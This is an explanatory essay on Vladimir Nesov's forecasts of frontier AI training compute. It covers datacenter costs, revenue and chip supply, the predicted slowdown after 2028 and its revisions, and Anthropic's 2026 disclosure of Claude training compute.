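Nesov's first price for Abilene, $25–30bn, covered only the racks. He later noticed that Crusoe's part of the project was apparently worth $15bn by itself. That paid for the buildings, substations, gas generators and cooling, but none of the servers or networking, which were Oracle's responsibility. His new estimate had two parts:

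- 400,000 chips fill about 5,600 racks. At $5m per rack, including the network between racks, the computing hardware costs about $27bn.
- Crusoe's $15bn brings the total to $42bn, or $7.5m per rack and $105,000 per chip. He gave the range as $40–45bn.

Nesov thought people usually leave out the cost of buildings and substations because these last much longer than chips, so their cost per year is small. But the new racks need far more power and cooling in the same space than older datacenters can supply. A company that wants a system like Abilene therefore has to pay for the buildings and substations at the same time as the chips, so a given budget buys about 30% less compute.

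Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $31.2bn, or $78,000 per chip, which is nearer to Nesov's first estimate than to his second. This total is hard to reconcile with a $15bn share for Crusoe, because it would leave only $16bn for the computing hardware, or about $40,000 per chip. That is slightly less than the $42,000 Nesov used for an H100 with its server and networking, even though a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast. Either Epoch AI's total leaves out part of the buildings and power supply, or the $15bn covers more than Nesov thought. This evidence can't narrow the cost much further than $30–45bn.

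### Could a run 100 times GPT-4.5's follow by 2027?

Even at the lower price, the next large step would be enormously expensive. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research within about two years. OpenBrain's models need training runs far larger than any before. A LessWrong commenter questioned whether a run 100 times the size of the last one would happen. The commenter doubted that investors would put up $100bn after the disappointment of GPT-4.5, and was willing to bet against such a run before 2027.

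Nesov's reply set out what would have to happen, starting from Abilene at its original price of about $30bn:

1. OpenAI expected revenue of about $12bn in 2025. The scenario's baseline has revenue tripling every year.
2. Racks of Rubin chips arrive about a year and a half after the Blackwell racks. In that time revenue grows fivefold, to $60bn a year.
3. Investors keep funding in proportion to revenue, so the $30bn for Abilene becomes $150bn.
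4. At $5m each, $150bn buys 30,000 Rubin racks, which need 5 GW.
5. A Rubin rack does twice the BF16 work of a Blackwell rack, and there are more than four times as many of them. Together they have roughly ten times Abilene's computing speed, enough for a 5e28 FLOPs model later in 2027. GPT-4.5 had about 3e26, on his estimate.

He called this "borderline implausible technologically" if only the AI company believed in such a fast timeline. Nvidia and its suppliers would have to build extra factories in 2025 and 2026 for an order that nobody could place until late 2026, and they had good reason to doubt it would come. He thought 0.5 to 2 GW of Rubin racks by early 2027 was more likely. A company might also prefer to save some of the money for Rubin Ultra, the stronger version due soon after, which would mean a model trained with about 2e28 FLOPs in 2027.

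The commenter was more troubled by the third step, and called proportional funding "a huge leap of faith". They argued that SoftBank, which was supplying most of the money for Abilene, would not provide $100bn for another if the next model disappointed. Nesov had already conceded that raising "this kind of absurd amount of money" was a separate matter.

He also compared his numbers with the compute forecast behind the scenario. He expected at most 1e28 BF16 FLOPs in late 2026, and thought more than 1e28 to 4e28 in late 2027 very unlikely. The top of those ranges was close to the figures for the scenario's models. The forecast's author agreed with him about Rubin's speed and timing. The author had written the forecast before Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, but added that automated researchers in the scenario would already be creating urgent demand for more chips by 2027.

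OpenAI's revenue has since followed the assumed path closely. If revenue totals $12bn in 2025 and triples smoothly every year, it comes to $3.3bn in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.9bn in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI took in $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

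The next three quarters are less certain. Nesov's $60bn covers the twelve months from summer 2026 to summer 2027. Starting from $10bn, continued tripling would give $63bn over that period. But Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put annualised revenue at about $50bn at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026). If it stayed at that level, revenue for the twelve months would be about $47bn. OpenAI says revenue is growing rapidly, and two months is a short time to judge by.

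The hardware is far behind the assumed path. The system Nesov described has 30,000 Rubin racks, which hold 2.16 million chips. Oracle delivered a little over 300,000 GPUs to all its customers in its quarter to August 2026, almost three times the previous quarter's capacity. At that rate, it would need about seven quarters to supply the system. Its capital spending on all projects that quarter was $28.45bn, less than a fifth of the $150bn. Constellation Research also quotes Magouyrk as saying that Oracle would deliver its first Rubin systems in the following quarter, which ran to the end of November.

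No single site is close to 5 GW either. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a newer Memphis site now owned by SpaceXAI, as the largest known AI datacenter, at 1,246 MW of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site is second at 1,037 MW, and Abilene is third. OpenAI's next big Texas site, in neighbouring Shackelford County, had no operating capacity when Epoch AI surveyed the Stargate projects in 2026. Epoch AI expected it to reach 2 GW at the end of 2028. Revenue has grown as fast as the scenario required, but that has not been enough to produce a 5 GW Rubin system by early 2027.

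## 2025–2026: the forecast of a slowdown, the disputes over it and the later revisions

In late 2024, Nesov's main doubt about a $150bn training system was whether anyone would pay for it. The following spring, he developed that doubt into a forecast. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute can keep growing at its current pace until about 2029, but that if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then, growth will fall to the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Nesov did not particularly expect this outcome, but told commenters he wrote the post because he couldn't confidently rule it out.

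His argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-4's training system of 2022 had a peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s, and Abilene would have about 1.1e21 in 2026. By his figures that is a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55x a year.
2. Part of the growth comes from better price-performance. Between the H100 systems of 2024 and the GB200 systems of 2026, a dollar bought 1.42x more computing speed each year, close to the long-run trend of 1.39x that Epoch AI had measured.
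3. The rest comes from spending. The cost of the largest system rose from $4–5bn to $22–28bn in those two years, or 2.35x a year.
4. At that rate, a system would cost $140bn in 2028 and $770bn in 2030. He thought companies probably couldn't pay the second price without much more capable AI.
5. Once spending stops rising, only the price-performance gain of about 1.4x a year is left. The 2028 system would have 2,000 times the computing speed of GPT-4's. Another 2,000-fold gain at 1.4x a year would take about 22 years, until 2050.

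The two parts multiply to 3.3x a year, slightly below 3.55x, because they cover only 2024 to 2026 and growth was faster in the previous two years. The costs also predate Nesov's higher estimate for Abilene. If spending starts from $40–45bn and grows at the same rate, it reaches $220–250bn in 2028, so the money would run out sooner.

Nesov describes growth after the slowdown as 3.7 times slower, comparing how long compute takes to grow by a given multiple. It doubles every 6.6 months when growing 3.55 times a year and about every 25 months when growing 1.4 times a year. The ratio of these times is log 3.55 divided by log 1.4, or a little under 3.8, whereas the ratio of the annual growth factors is only about 2.5.

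### Limits on data and on reasoning training

More compute is less useful without new text to train on. Nesov expected text to run short early because mixture-of-experts models, which are sparse (they use only some of their parameters at a time), need more data. According to a January 2025 paper, a model that uses one thirty-second of its parameters at a time needs about six times as much data per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them. Meta had measured a best ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, so Nesov used 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparse one. At that ratio, a sparse model trained with 4e27 FLOPs would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before any filtering.

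Companies can train on the same data more than once. In one study, five passes over the same text worked almost as well as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes were somewhat useful. The largest disclosed datasets were 36 to 40 trillion tokens, so five passes would supply up to 200 trillion. A sparse 2028 model trained with 5e28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion, or 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens. A less sparse model, which uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, would need only 280 trillion.

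One commenter pointed out that the repetition study used datasets below 1 trillion tokens, and that much larger datasets might already repeat the same ideas in different words, so fewer passes over them might be useful. Nesov answered that ordinary scaling laws include such diminishing returns. He also noted that repeating good text can be better than adding bad text, since in the same study two passes over the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia beat one pass over the whole.

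Slower pretraining would matter less if reasoning training could take its place. This training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model works on problems whose answers a program can check. Nesov cited a paper that tested models before and after RLVR, with many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that RLVR mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The training runs lasted only 150 to 450 steps, so they were weak evidence about much longer training. Nesov expected the question to stay open until about 2028.

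### How sharp would the slowdown be?

Commenters mostly accepted that growth in compute would slow. One argued that AI progress would slow two or three years later, because companies take time to learn how to use much larger systems, and because research on algorithms runs into diminishing returns only gradually when the supply of chips stops growing. If growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, this commenter expected progress to be obviously slower only by 2031 or 2032.

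The same commenter expected computing to get cheaper unusually fast before 2030, partly because Nvidia would lose most of its profit margin. That could cut the cost of a datacenter by 30–60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years, since it can happen only once. If it came early, it would add to the fast growth of the 2020s and increase the contrast with the 2030s. He later put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a datacenter's cost. On that estimate, removing all of it would save less than a year.

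Another commenter started from the supply of chips. In this model, chips improve by 1.35x a year in the near term, production grows by 1.65x, and the share of all chips used in one training run grows by 1.5x. Together these give about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's rate. After the slowdown, the share stops growing, production grows by 1.3x and chips improve by 1.2x, giving 1.56x a year. Growth is then 2.8 times slower than before, compared with Nesov's 3.7.

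Nesov came close to the same result by reconsidering the budget, though he did not think one company's share of the world's chips was a meaningful limit. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26bn in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could spend about $80bn a year. If spending grew about as much again, the largest AI companies of 2050 could spend $420bn a year. A training system that took two years' budget would cost $840bn, six times the $140bn cost of the 2028 system. A sixfold increase equals about five years of growth at 1.4x a year, so he moved the second 2,000-fold gain from 2050 to 2045.

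That amounts to spending growth of 1.1x a year on top of 1.4x for price-performance, or about 1.55x in total. Nesov expected this growth to be uneven, with a painful slump in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

The 1.4x yearly rate of chip improvement is also uncertain. One objection was that chips improve because companies spend ever more on research, so improvement might nearly stop if chip sales levelled off. Nesov accepted that this would make the slowdown worse. He treated 1.4x as a historical trend to adjust from, and noted that chip research takes years to produce results, so the heavy spending of the 2020s might still be improving chips in the 2030s. Uncertainty about the rate seems a more serious problem for his forecast than profit margins, because a small change in a yearly rate compounds over two decades.

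Nesov's budget calculation is not the only reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps, selling products from one generation before paying for the next. Each step will also take longer, because larger projects need more time to go from the first decision to a product. Supply would also become a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now they can grow faster than total production by taking a larger share. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

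The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the slowdown in pretraining has already begun. In a series of posts, he argued that adding more chips to pretraining helps much less than it did before GPT-4. He estimated that this source of progress had roughly halved, and called it "at least a temporary slump". He said that he disagreed with Nesov less than readers might think, and that he was not criticising research that makes pretraining more efficient. Much of their disagreement is about timing. Nesov thought some of the benefit of the 2024 systems was still to come, because companies lacked the hardware to serve larger models to users and so had not yet used those systems fully.

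### Two gigawatts instead of five

In autumn 2025, Nesov moved his forecast for the start of the slowdown earlier. OpenAI and Nvidia had announced plans for 10 GW of datacenters, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford expected a 10 GW OpenAI cluster to be running around 2027–2028. Nesov replied that no such cluster existed. Nvidia had promised to invest as OpenAI added each gigawatt across all its sites, and those sites would not form a single training system. Wildeford withdrew the prediction, saying he had misunderstood the plan.

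The largest training systems had been growing about sixfold in power every two years, from 22 MW in 2022 to 150 MW in 2024 and 900 MW in 2026. Continuing that trend would mean about 5 GW in 2028, but Nesov now expected only 2 GW in 2027–2028. OpenAI's announced projects came to about 7 GW over three years, but none was a single site of the required size. He argued that a company planning a huge training run would prefer one large site to several linked ones, because a single site would leave more training methods open. A comment apparently by Nesov on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts 5 GW campuses in 2029–2031.

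Nesov thought the slowdown might not become visible to users until 2028–2029, because models trained on the 2026 systems might not be released until 2027 or 2028.

Growth in the largest sites had not slowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one datacenter had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, which matches Nesov's rate for 2024 to 2026. This supports his account of the trend, but it can't yet test a forecast for the years after 2026.

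### The projections to 2031

By 2026 Nesov had raised his power estimates again. Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to have about 10 GW at the end of 2027, and Nesov assumed OpenAI could match that. For later years he relied on a SemiAnalysis forecast of worldwide capacity, which he took to imply 17 GW per leading company in late 2028 and 40 GW in 2030. He guessed that a company would use roughly a quarter to a third of its capacity to pretrain its largest model.

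The table gives the results from Nesov's 2026 post on model sizes. Each model trains for three months at 40% utilisation, mostly on hardware installed by the end of the previous year. Nesov assumed FP8 throughout. The last column converts his totals to BF16, using each chip's ratio between the two formats.

| Model year | Power for pretraining | Hardware | FLOPs in FP8 | Same run in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
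| 2024 | 50 MW | 32,000 H100s | 2e26 | 1e26 |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 100,000 H100s | 6e26 | 3e26 |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 200,000 H100s or equivalent | 1.3e27 | 6.5e26 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Blackwell or equivalent | 6e27 | 3e27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 | 1e28 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 | 1.8e28 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 | 2.3e28 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | Feynman, the generation after Rubin | 2.2e29 | not known |

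In FP8, compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 and 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, so the yearly growth rate falls from 3.9x to 2.2x. Between 2029 and 2031 the rate is only about 1.7x, not far above the rate in the revised long-run forecast.

The number format obscures part of the slowdown. The fourfold increase from 2028 to 2029 comes largely from Rubin's much faster FP8, and in BF16 the increase is less than twofold. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that a $140bn system in 2028 could train a model with 5e28 BF16 FLOPs. The nearest equivalent in the table is the 2029 model, listed at 5 GW but only 1.8e28.

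Nesov also began to estimate how large a model could be and still give users up to 80 tokens a second. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. A model too large for one scale-up domain must be split across several, which process each token in turn, and each adds a delay. He calculated limits of about 1.1 trillion total parameters for an H200 server in 2024, 27 trillion for two GB200 racks in 2025 and 83 trillion for four Rubin racks in 2027.

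By his estimates, the best model for the compute of 2024 would have had 4.2 trillion parameters, far above the limit for that year's servers, so companies had a reason to train smaller models. His 2026 model has 10 trillion parameters, which is within the limit for that year's servers. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, apparently by Nesov, gives a similar size for Anthropic's Mythos, based on the memory of Google's newest chips. This calculation shows that such a model would be practical to serve, but it is weak evidence about how Anthropic trained Mythos.

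The data shortage is milder at first in these projections than in the 2025 post. Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, including video and other data, and the 2026 model needs only 160 trillion. The 2028 model would need 900 trillion and the 2031 model 3,000 trillion. He assumes that companies will make up the shortfall equally, in multiplicative terms, by repeating data and by using larger models than would otherwise be best. The 2031 model would make about four passes over the data and have four times the ideal number of active parameters. He guesses that the improvement from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds of the improvement from 2026 to 2028.

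### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 1e26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed to LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

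Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3e26 FLOPs in FP8. In his reply to backslashN, he accepted that several were probably below 1e26, most likely versions 4.5 to 4.8. His revised guess changes three inputs:

- Anthropic used about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000.
- It trained in BF16 instead of FP8, which halves the total again.
- The model has 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and saw 60 tokens for each instead of 120.

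The rule of 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token gives 7e25 FLOPs for the new model, a quarter of the old estimate. Anthropic has not confirmed any of these inputs, and other combinations would also come to less than 1e26 FLOPs.

Kaplan's claim covers "most" of the year's models, so Mythos 5, which Nesov had tentatively matched to his 1.3e27 estimate for 2026, could be an exception. Nesov believes that Mythos and the related Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 1e26. But he now uses 3e26 in BF16 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. That would take 100,000 H100s, half the system in his table, three months.

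Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. A slowdown in compute might therefore not slow AI progress as much. It could still slow progress indirectly, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. backslashN worried that governments could no longer rely on monitoring large datacenters to enforce an international agreement. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He estimated that the new methods of 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient, in which case a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would still need around 1e26 FLOPs.

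Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run until January 2027. Nesov had expected a frontier model of that year to use 6e27 FLOPs in FP8, but he now expects about 1.5e27 in BF16. The change of format accounts for a factor of two in this fourfold reduction. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips could do 3e27 FLOPs in BF16 in three months, so his new figure implies a system half that size or a run half as long.
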